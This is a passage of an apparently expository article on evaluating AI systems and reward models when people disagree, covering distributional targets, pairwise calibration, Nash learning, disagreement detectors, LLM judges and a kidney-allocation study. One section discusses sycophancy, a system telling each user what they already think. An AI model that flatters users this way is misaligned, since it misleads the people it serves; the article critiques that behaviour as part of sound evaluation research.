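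A reward model that gives each response a single score can represent disagreement about a pair by giving the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn to do this. They trained Bradley-Terry models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on one majority label per pair or on every annotator's judgment separately. They then recorded each model's predicted probability that the response it scored higher would be preferred, which is always at least 0.5.

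| Test pairs | Number of pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, annotators agree | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| MultiPref, annotators diverge | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| MultiPref, mostly ties | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| HelpSteer2, annotators agree | 298 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| HelpSteer2, annotators diverge | 147 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| HelpSteer2, mostly ties | 117 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

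On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was about as decisive when annotators diverged (0.798) as when they agreed (0.786). Its decisiveness averaged 0.820 on the 74 pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. It was less decisive on ties, so it had learned to identify pairs that most people find equally good, but not pairs that divide them.

Training on all annotations lowered the MultiPref model's average confidence by 0.117 on agreed pairs and by 0.135 on divergent ones, which left the two averages almost equal. The HelpSteer2 model was already somewhat less confident on divergent pairs, and training on all annotations widened that gap only from 0.029 to 0.040.

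HelpSteer2 also has separate ratings for each response, so Zhang and colleagues could train models to predict those ratings. Models trained on averaged ratings predicted a difference between the two responses of 0.811 points on agreed pairs and 0.706 on divergent ones. But the predicted difference was 0.834 on pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, so these models too rated one response clearly higher where annotators disagreed most.

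An earlier reward model had a similar weakness. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a widely downloaded model built on DeBERTa-V3 on 150 pairs of responses from six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between their average estimate and the model's prediction was 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several.

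Part of that drop could be a statistical effect. If the estimates for prompts with several answers are all close to an even split, they vary less, which tends to lower the correlation. But the average gap between prediction and estimate was also larger, 26 percentage points compared with 16. The estimates are guesses about other people, so this is weaker evidence than a count of actual preferences.

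Padmakumar and colleagues then retrained the model to separate two responses by a wider margin when ten judgments simulated by another language model agreed. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.626, still well below the correlation for the other prompts.

Both experiments used small, older reward models, and larger ones may be better at recognising disagreement. An evaluator can test this by running the same comparison on any reward model, as long as the test data include individual annotations.

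### Five treatments in one experiment

The toxicity experiment mentioned earlier compares averaging the ratings with keeping every rating and with dropping disputed cases. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts. They rated toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, or about three per response.

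The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The training method was direct preference optimization, which uses preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. In a check on 50 responses, its scores agreed with human experts' scores about 85 percent of the time.

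| Treatment | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rating picked at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | −0.039 |

The last label count is an estimate. Raters disagreed on an average of 85.3 percent of responses across the five qualities, which leaves about 15 percent, or 260, with full consensus. The other counts follow from the design. Ali and colleagues don't report how many training examples each treatment produced, and those numbers may differ from the label counts because each example needs both a preferred and a rejected response.

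Full consensus could have done poorly largely because it had about a twentieth as many labels as the version that kept every rating. The amount of data is less likely to explain the other differences. Averaging and majority vote started with the same number of labels, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more. Keeping every rating provided three times as many labels as averaging, but the further gain was only 0.013, and Ali and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

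Majority vote probably did poorly for a simpler reason. With about three raters and five possible ratings, the raters can easily all give different answers, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. In those cases, majority vote is the same as picking one rating at random, while averaging still uses all of them. This may be why majority vote and random picking performed almost equally. Majority vote might do better with more raters or fewer possible ratings.

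The disagreement rate counts two people as disagreeing if one chose "agree" and the other "strongly agree" when asked whether a response was toxic, although both found it toxic. The full-consensus treatment therefore removed many responses on which raters differed only in degree. A filter that removed only opposed judgments would have kept more data and might have done better.

Using a scale with fewer points also made training less effective. When every rating was kept, toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point version and 0.198 with a two-point version. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

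An average depends on who gives the ratings as well as how the evaluator combines them. After adjustment for other characteristics, men had about 18 percent lower odds than women of giving the same response a higher toxicity rating. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. An average over a panel with more men would therefore set a slightly more lenient target, even if no individual changed their standards.

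The experiment measures only how toxic the trained models were, so it can't show which treatment best represents what people think. It also can't show how much of the full-consensus result comes from removing disagreement. To find out, researchers could train one model on the roughly 260 responses with full consensus and another on 260 responses drawn at random from the whole set, each labeled with its average rating. If both models did equally badly, the small size of the dataset would explain the poor results.

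## Keeping the disagreement in the target

A metric can keep the disagreement instead of averaging the judgments. For a contested case, it can use a distributional target, which records what share of people gave each judgment. For circular preferences, it can use a pairwise preference model, which predicts how many people prefer one response to another without having to give each response a single score.

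### Scoring a system against shares

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that the friend's novel is bad. In a survey, 60 percent of people think the system should advise honesty and 40 percent think tact. An evaluator runs the system many times and records how often it gives each answer.

The simplest score is the absolute difference in shares. If $p_i$ is the share of people who favor answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of runs in which the system gives it, then

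$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

A perfect match scores 0, and a system that gives only answers nobody favors scores 1. With two answers, $D$ is the gap between the two percentages, so a system that advises honesty 90 percent of the time scores 0.3.

Cross-entropy is the main alternative:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

This is the penalty used to train reward models, averaged over people. It is lowest when the system's shares equal the people's, but that minimum is zero only when everyone agrees. For a 60–40 split it is 0.673. Cross-entropy penalizes a system much more heavily than the absolute difference does if the system almost never gives an answer some people favor. If the system advises tact once in a hundred runs, $H$ is 1.85, and if it never does, $H$ is infinite.

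The absolute difference can mislead when each case has only one recorded judgment, because the recorded share is then either 0 or 100 percent. A system that matches the true 60–40 split is off by 0.48 on average, while one that always advises honesty is off by 0.40. Cross-entropy doesn't have this flaw, because its average over single judgments is lowest when the system matches the 60–40 split.

### Three systems on one contested case

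One system always advises honesty, another picks at random and advises honesty 60 percent of the time, and another describes both views without choosing.

| System | Absolute difference | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always advises honesty | 0.40 | Infinite |
| Advises honesty 60% of the time, at random | 0 | 0.673 |
| Describes both views | No natural score | No natural score |

The random system gets the best possible score on both measures. But each user receives only one sampled response, as Chawla and colleagues point out. If users' views match those in the survey, the system that always advises honesty gives 60 percent of users the advice they favor. The random system does so for only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

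The system that describes both views gives neither of the two answers, so the evaluator has to decide how to count its reply:

| How the evaluator counts the reply | Absolute difference | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| As half an answer for each side | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| As a separate answer, which nobody in the survey gave | 1 | Infinite |
| By the shares it mentions, if it says about 60% favor honesty | 0 | 0.673 |

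The same reply can get the best possible score or the worst, and nothing in the survey favors one convention over the others.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a system can respond to disagreement: covering the range of views, answering faithfully from a perspective the user specifies, and matching how common each view is. It argues that success at one can't substitute for success at another. A reply that describes both views covers the range, but $D$ and $H$ measure only how well a system matches frequencies.

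A system can match the frequencies on every question without its answers resembling any person's. Suppose the same 60 percent of people surveyed favor honesty about the novel and honesty about a friend's new haircut, and the other 40 percent favor tact about both. A system that draws each answer independently matches both targets, but 48 percent of the time it recommends honesty about one and tact about the other, a combination none of those people holds. This matters for work such as *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which trains models on the distribution of people's values for each question. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the system's combinations of answers with people's, as well as its single answers.

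### Pairwise calibration

The same idea applies to reward models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set of them, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. With $k$ reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to 1, the predicted share is

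$$\hat{p}(A \succ B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average of $(\hat{p} - p)^2$ over pairs, where $p$ is the annotators' share. On a 60–40 pair, one reward model that votes with the majority has an error of 0.16. Two that disagree, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, have none.

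A set of reward models can also reproduce a Condorcet cycle, even if each model is consistent. If three equally weighted models rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of them rank A above B, two-thirds rank B above C, and two-thirds rank C above A.

The researchers trained sets of up to eight reward models, built on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. They trained each new model on the error left by the earlier ones, then readjusted all the weights. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve, even by always voting with the majority. The gains levelled off at about six models. One of the four datasets, PersonalLLM, uses scores from models instead of human annotators.

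The comparison somewhat favors the sets because it counts a single reward model as one all-or-nothing vote per pair. A Bradley-Terry model whose scores differ by 0.41 predicts a 60–40 split, so it would also have no error on that pair if its output were read as a probability. Halpern and colleagues count votes because they intend to train a separate system on each reward model, and the result of that training depends largely on which response scores higher.

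The reward models in a set did differ from each other. The researchers had each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and measured how similar the rankings were, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 reversed. For MultiPref, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from −0.33 to 0.69.

In theory, the set doesn't need to be large. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and build one reward model to copy each annotator's ranking, the expected error on a pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is never more than $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five reward models would keep the expected error at or below 0.01. The same formula gives the error that comes from having few annotators. With four judgments of a 60–40 pair, even a perfectly calibrated set would appear to have an average error of 0.06.

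The method assumes that each annotator has a consistent ranking, so it can reproduce only some circular majorities. A consistent annotator can agree with at most two of the judgments "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If all annotators are consistent, the shares who agree with each judgment therefore add up to at most 200 percent. If each share is 80 percent, they add up to 240, which means at least 40 percent of annotators have circular preferences and no set of ordinary reward models can match the shares.

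### Predicting preferences between pairs

A general preference model can match circular preferences because it predicts each preference from both responses together. The most direct version takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that people prefer one over the other. It can represent any circle, but ranking 100 responses requires running it on all 4,950 pairs, and its prediction may change if the two responses are given in the opposite order.

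*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes a cheaper version that reads each response once and gives it a list of numbers. With two numbers per response, $(a_1, a_2)$ for A and $(b_1, b_2)$ for B, the log odds that people prefer A are

$$s(A, B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the predictions for the two orders always agree. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_1 - b_1$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

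Letting both numbers vary makes circles possible. We can draw responses A, B and C as arrows from the origin, 120 degrees apart and each about 0.89 long. The formula then gives log odds of 0.69, or a two-thirds majority, for A over B, B over C and C over A, as in the Condorcet cycle. With enough numbers per response, a model of this kind can represent any table of pairwise preferences. But neither the model nor the pooled comparisons it learns from can show which kind of incoherence produced a circle.

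Two numbers are too few if another response, D, beats all three members of the circle. To beat them all, D's arrow would need the other three to lie within the half-turn on one side of it, but three arrows that form a circle never fit within a half-turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that four numbers are enough for some such cases, but that for any fixed length of list there is a circle for which the model fails. Their solution is to add an ordinary score:

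$$s(A, B) = [r(A) - r(B)] + c(A, B)$$

Here $r$ is a Bradley-Terry score and $c$ is a circular term with the same form as before. D gets a high score, and the circular term represents the preferences among the other three.

They tested this on artificial data with three responses that beat each other in a circle and a fourth, D, that beats all three. The models' accuracy rose from about 50 percent to 75 percent and then towards 100 percent. The plateau at 75 percent is what we would expect from a model that gets the three comparisons with D right and guesses the other three. The combined model passed this stage faster than the purely circular model with four numbers and ended up more accurate. The purely circular model with two numbers never learned the circle.

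The results on ordinary test data are much less impressive. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench 2, using the better of two sizes for the general and combined models.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

When Huang and colleagues removed a constraint from the larger Llama version of their model, its average score rose from 70.67 to 71.25, above every figure in that row. Differences of less than a point are therefore weak evidence that one design is better. More importantly, most of RewardBench 2 scores models on picking the one correct response out of four, so it can't measure how well a model represents circular human preferences.

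The circular term also doesn't measure how circular people's preferences are. The theory behind the split requires the lists of numbers to average zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and the researchers acknowledge that the circular term may have absorbed part of the consistent ranking. An evaluator who wants the circular share should apply the Hodge decomposition to the human judgments.

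Another measure, from Koriyama and Liang's *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), is the largest gap between the pairwise preferences and the closest fit that scores can provide. In log odds, this gap is zero when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and 0.69 for the symmetric Condorcet cycle.

### Choosing responses when no response beats all others

A pairwise model can represent a circle, but a system still has to answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats the choice as a game between two systems, each of which picks a mixture of responses. The aim is a mixture $\pi$ that does as well as possible against the strongest rival mixture $\pi'$:

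$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. Either side could copy the other and win half the time, so the best mixture wins at least half the time against every rival.

For the symmetric Condorcet cycle, we can work the mixture out by hand. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of A, B and C. People prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability 2/3, and a response wins half the time against itself. The mixture's chances of winning are then

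$$\text{against A: } \frac{a}{2} + \frac{b}{3} + \frac{2c}{3} \qquad \text{against B: } \frac{2a}{3} + \frac{b}{2} + \frac{c}{3} \qquad \text{against C: } \frac{a}{3} + \frac{2b}{3} + \frac{c}{2}$$

Because $a + b + c = 1$, the three expressions add up to 3/2. None can be below 1/2, so each must equal 1/2. Setting the expression for A to 1/2 gives $b = c$, and doing the same for B gives $a = c$, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 1/3. By contrast, a system that always gives A would win only a third of the time against a rival that always gives C.

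An evaluator could use the lowest of these chances as a score. In the novel example, this would reverse the ranking from the distributional measures. The system that always advises honesty never wins less than half the time, while the random system wins only 46 percent of the time against it.

Liu and colleagues proved that no reward model can match every majority in a cycle. They also show that the Nash solution mixes responses when no response beats all the others by majority, and gives all the weight to a single response when one does. In the earlier example of the user whose dog has died, Nash learning would always give the practical steps, because 60 percent of people prefer them to each alternative.

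Nash learning therefore preserves circular preferences better than minority preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of nearly equal size that want different answers. Both reward-based training and Nash learning always give the slightly larger group's answer, so the system switches completely if a few people change sides.

This result assumes training without the penalty that developers usually include for moving away from the starting model. In the formula for reward-based training in the social-choice survey by Halpern and colleagues, a response's final share is proportional to its starting share times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and the scores reflect a 60–40 split. The trained system then gives the majority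 answer 60 percent of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 88 percent of the time if it is 5. The spread of a system's answers can therefore depend on the strength of the penalty as well as on what people think.

Even when Nash learning mixes responses, its shares need not match the population's. Suppose 40 percent of people rank the responses ABC, 20 percent BCA, and 40 percent CAB. Then 80 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A.

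| Response | People who rank it first | Share in the Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 60% |

When majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, each response's share is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because the margin between A and B is the largest.

A different rule, random dictatorship, draws a person at random and gives their first choice. It would give A, B and C in proportion to the middle column, but pairwise comparisons don't always reveal first choices. If half the people rank the responses ABC and half CBA, every pair splits evenly and nobody ranks B first. If half rank them BAC and half CAB, every pair still splits evenly, but nobody ranks A first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons and choose a mixture that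 gives each group's favorite at least some fraction of its share. If an evaluator can still collect data, it is easier to ask people for their favorite.

Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is pessimistic because it optimizes against the strongest possible rival. They suggest starting from one response and repeatedly moving to another, with a higher chance of moving to responses that people prefer to the current one. They prove that when scores can nearly represent people's preferences, this procedure, Nash learning and reward-based training give nearly the same result, provided all three include the penalty. The choice among the three matters mainly when preferences are strongly circular.

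### Ties and disputes

An even split can also mean that nobody minds which response they get. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 covers this situation with 102 prompts that have several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues combine two checks into one score. All the correct answers must score above all the incorrect ones, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Some invented reward scores show the difference:

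| Red | Green | Brown (incorrect) | Correct answers above incorrect | Gap larger than spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes (1.8 against 0.4) |
| 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Yes | No (1.0 against 4.0) |
| 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | No | No |

The second reward model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones but strongly favors "red". A system trained on it would probably answer "red" almost every time.

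Huang and colleagues cite their Ties results as evidence that their combined model handles such cases better. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 73.53 to 74.51, a difference of one prompt out of 102.

A dispute needs different treatment from a tie, although forced choices can produce an even split in both. Giving either color disappoints nobody, but if people were evenly split over the novel, either piece of advice would go against what half of them want. Equal scores correctly describe everyone's view of the two colors, but they would miss the fact that each person prefers one piece of advice to the other.

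An evaluator who builds a distributional target needs to let annotators report ties and say how strong their preferences are. A good Ties score doesn't show that a reward model can detect disputes, since the models Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref learned to detect ties but not disputes.

RewardBench 2 mostly avoids disputes. To keep its safety questions uncontroversial, it leaves out requests that concern subjective matters, are underspecified, treat the model as human, or exceed the model's technical abilities. Leaving out underspecified requests removes one of the common causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found.

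### Popular views and good conduct

The main objection to distributional targets is that a system can match the spread of opinion and still act badly. If 40 percent of people favor a discriminatory hiring rule, a system that recommends it 40 percent of the time matches the target perfectly but treats applicants unjustly. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that popularity wouldn't make a discriminatory policy just, and that preferences are evidence about what a system should do but not the final standard. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accurately calls distribution matching a descriptive approach. A survey describes what people think, but showing what a system should say takes a further argument.

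A system that matches the spread of answers can still be flattering its users. Suppose 60 percent of users already favor honesty about the novel. A system that tells each user what they already think advises honesty 60 percent of the time, as does the system that picks at random, so the two get the same score. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that when people disagree, a good system should not simply mirror the user's view and should be able to hold a different one under pressure. If it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or to please them. The overall distribution of answers doesn't show whether a system meets these requirements.

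One reply is that a single majority label has the same problem. If 60 percent of people favor the discriminatory rule, a metric built on majority labels rewards a system for always recommending it. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make sampling from the population a good way to decide whom to hire.

A more convincing approach is to score a system's estimates of what people think separately from its advice. An evaluator can ask the system what share of people would favor each answer and score that estimate with cross-entropy. A separate test can score the advice against a standard such as honesty or fairness. The system that always advises honesty could do well on both tests if it correctly estimates that 40 percent of people disagree. Used this way, a distributional target doesn't imply that the minority is right, although someone still has to defend the standard for the advice.

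Another reply is to use distributional targets only for disagreements in which every side is acceptable. Differences over length or tone are good candidates once the evaluator has corrected factual errors, but disagreements in which one side relies on a discriminatory rule are not.

A filter for unusual views can't make this distinction. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of reward models can stay fairly well calibrated after losing its extreme outliers, which they define by how often a reward model disagrees with a random annotator. But a harmful view can be common. On contested data, the definition may also exclude almost nothing. In HelpSteer2, an average of 74 percent of annotators side with the majority, so even a reward model that always takes the minority's side disagrees with a random annotator only 74 percent of the time. If the theorem is set to limit outliers to half the total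 weight, an outlier must disagree at least three times as often as the best possible model, which here means more than 78 percent of the time, so no reward model could qualify.

Halpern and colleagues don't recommend pairwise calibration for every question. On highly contested or sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer is often safer than one that mirrors the population, and that refusing to answer is sometimes safer too. They add that too many refusals make a system less useful, and that a seemingly neutral answer can still favor one side through its framing.

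## Flagging contested cases and scoring how the system handles them

A distributional target still compares a system's answers with people's. An evaluator can instead flag the contested cases and score how the system handles them:

1. Mark each case on which people's judgments conflict by more than a stated amount.
2. Take the marked cases out of the agreement score.
3. Decide what good conduct would look like on each of them.
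4. Score that conduct separately.

An evaluator who stops after step 2 has simply dropped the cases.

Good conduct depends on why people disagree. An evaluator might use rules like these:

| Source of the disagreement | Earns credit | Loses credit |
|---|---|---|
| The request has two readings | Asking which one the user means, or answering both | Guessing without saying so |
| People differ on length or format | Choosing one and changing it on request | Asking before every reply |
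| People hold opposed moral views | Describing the dispute, or declining to choose | Presenting one side as settled |
| The considerations are closely balanced | Expressing indecision and explaining it | Sounding certain |

### Detecting contested cases automatically

Collecting several judgments for every case is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict where people will disagree. One design gives each response a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean $\mu$ for how good people find the response on average and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for how much they differ. To find contested pairs, the researchers compute

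$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight they tuned on 500 examples. A low value suggests a dispute.

With $\lambda = 1$, if two responses have means of 3.0 and 2.8 and both standard deviations are 0.2, the result is −0.2. If the means are 3 and 2 and both standard deviations are 1.5, the result is −2, so the detector ranks the second pair as more contested. An ordinary reward model provides only the gap between the scores, so using it would rank the first pair, which is close to a tie, as more contested.

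Another design predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if the joint probability of the lowest and highest ratings is high.

Zhang and colleagues measured detection with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divergent pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

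| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all annotations | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Shares of each rating | not tested | 0.648 |

On each dataset, the best distributional model beat the best Bradley-Terry model by about 0.16. The model with means and standard deviations predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did.

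An AUROC of 0.65 is still low for a detector. Suppose 120 of 1,000 pairs are contested, and the detector's scores for contested and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. If an evaluator flags the 120 highest-scoring pairs, only about 28 of them would be contested, compared with about 14 if the evaluator flagged 120 pairs at random.

### Asking a language model to predict disagreement

An evaluator can also ask a language model what share of people would choose each label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning improves these predictions. They used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and the HelpSteer2 preferences, and models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary chat models, which they tested both with and without instructions to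 reason step by step. Developers use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to train R1-style models to reason at length.

On cases where people were closely split, step-by-step reasoning improved the chat models' predictions in 70 percent of comparisons. The R1-style models beat the chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons on these cases, and forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found that the R1-style models' reasoning usually focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. The chat models' reasoning discussed differences between people more.

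Asking the model for the share directly worked much better than asking it for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. This matters for evaluators who treat the spread of a model's repeated answers as a sign of human disagreement.

None of the methods did the task very well. In the closely split cases, the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, so a program that always predicted an even split would be off by at most 0.167. Averaged over model sizes, every language-model method did worse than that on every dataset.

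Two small models that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels had much lower errors on the split HelpSteer2 cases (0.094 and 0.109), probably because they had learned to guess near the middle. Always predicting an even split would give an error of 0.1 when five annotators divide three to two. On a random sample of HelpSteer2, the small models' predictions had almost no correlation with actual disagreement (0.003 and 0.020), while the best chat model reached 0.230 on HelpSteer2. The small models did much better on hate speech, with correlations of 0.426 and 0.554.

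These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict disagreement better.

### Judges that name a winner

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge of which response is better. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge named a winner about as often when people were split as when they agreed:

| Human judgments | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
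|---|---|---|
| Agree on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly prefer opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Naming a winner can be reasonable when there is a majority, as in a three-to-one split, but it penalises a system that has a consistent policy for disputed requests, such as refusing whenever some people would consider an answer unsafe. On contested MultiPref pairs in which one response complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Among refusals, it preferred those that encouraged the user to seek professional help over those that only said they couldn't comply.

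Responses with clarifying questions also scored badly. On underspecified prompts, they averaged 6.94 out of 10, while responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48. Both are reasonable ways to handle an unclear request.

The researchers then used their detector on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some systems complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. A system asked for clarification on six of these, and its response lost in five. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the result fits the larger comparison.

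By contrast, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares three language models with human annotators on more than 27,000 pairs of responses and finds that the models favor refusing sensitive requests more often than people do. The studies used different judges and pairs, and Zhang and colleagues looked only at contested pairs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge is biased in a particular direction, and should test it on pairs that people have also judged.

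### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models express indecision where people do. They reused 14 choices from an earlier study with human participants. Each choice was between two patients who could differ in age, number of dependents and how much they drank before diagnosis. Nine choices varied one feature and five involved a trade-off, such as a 55-year-old with two dependents against an 18-year-old with none who drank less. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

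Across the 14 choices, 17.31 percent of human answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24 percent for Llama 3.3 70B (two of 840 answers) to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The figures for the models count departures from each model's own usual answer, not from the human majority. For example, when two patients differed only in whether they had one or two dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one dependent 92 percent of the time, contrary to the human preference, yet only the other 8 percent of its answers count as minority answers. The comparison shows that the models were decisive, but not that they agreed with people.

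It also compares many people with repeated answers from one model. A single person with firm views might also give the same answers 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would probably query one system repeatedly, so the relevant measure is the spread of that system's answers. That fairly describes how people use these systems, but it doesn't show that the system should vary its answers. Patients in identical situations could reasonably object if it did.

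A stronger criticism is that some of the models were decisive but not stable. When the researchers described the patients in the opposite order, Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice changed in 36 percent of the cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's never changed.

In a separate set of choices, more than 90 percent of people typically agreed when one patient was better on every feature, and the models matched them. When the features conflicted and people were divided, most models often favored the patient that fewer people chose.

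### Giving the models a way to be undecided

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the choices, while the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

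Flipping a coin still allocates the kidney, whereas asking for more information delays the decision. Someone might also choose the coin because they object to ranking patients by their drinking, even if they don't find the choice close. An evaluator who gives credit for indecision should therefore record which kind the system expressed.

To see whether training would help, Dickerson and colleagues used 40 decisions from each of 132 people. They trained four open models on the first 30 decisions and tested them on the last ten. The most accurate was Qwen-3-14B:

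| Decisions predicted correctly | Before training | After training | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients only | 58.0% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| Coin flip allowed | 45.2% | 65.8% | 64.4% |

The decision tree, a simple model trained only on these data, did about as well, so the language model's broader training seems to have added little.

Before training, none of the four models ever chose to flip the coin. After training, they often did, but more than 60 percent of their flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and they didn't flip on more than 75 percent of the decisions where the person had.

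Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the models had to predict individual decisions without knowing who made them. Suppose that in every case, one person in five flips the coin. A model that also flips a fifth of the time, at random, matches the population's rate, yet 80 percent of its flips fall on decisions where the person picked a patient. A fairer test would check whether the model flips more often in the cases where more people do.

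### Newer models and compromises

The newest model in the kidney study is Gemini 2.5 Pro, now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with the leading models of late 2026. Results on related dilemmas are mixed. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which covers 27 versions of the trolley problem, found that asking models to reason explicitly often made them more decisive and their moral choices more divergent.

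*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offers people and models four options: the two original sides, a compromise, and a reframing of the problem. When people chose the compromise or the reframing, models usually chose one of those two as well. Models agreed with people much less often when people chose one of the original sides. So at least some models avoid taking sides when a compromise is available.

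But a model that always chose the compromise would produce the same pattern, matching people whenever they wanted a compromise and never when they took a side. High agreement on compromises is good evidence of judgment only if the model also takes a side when people do.

### Consistency across opposed framings

Some tests of conduct don't need an agreed answer. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a system keeps the same position when the wording of a question favors the other side. It uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. For example, one prompt asks the system to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers overall, and its counterpart asks why it believes they are a necessary part of development.

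A language model judges how far the two replies agree, from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. If the system refuses both prompts, the pair gets 2, and if it refuses only one, the pair gets 0. With $\bar{s}$ as the average over all pairs, the final score is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{100(\bar{s} + 2)}{4}$$

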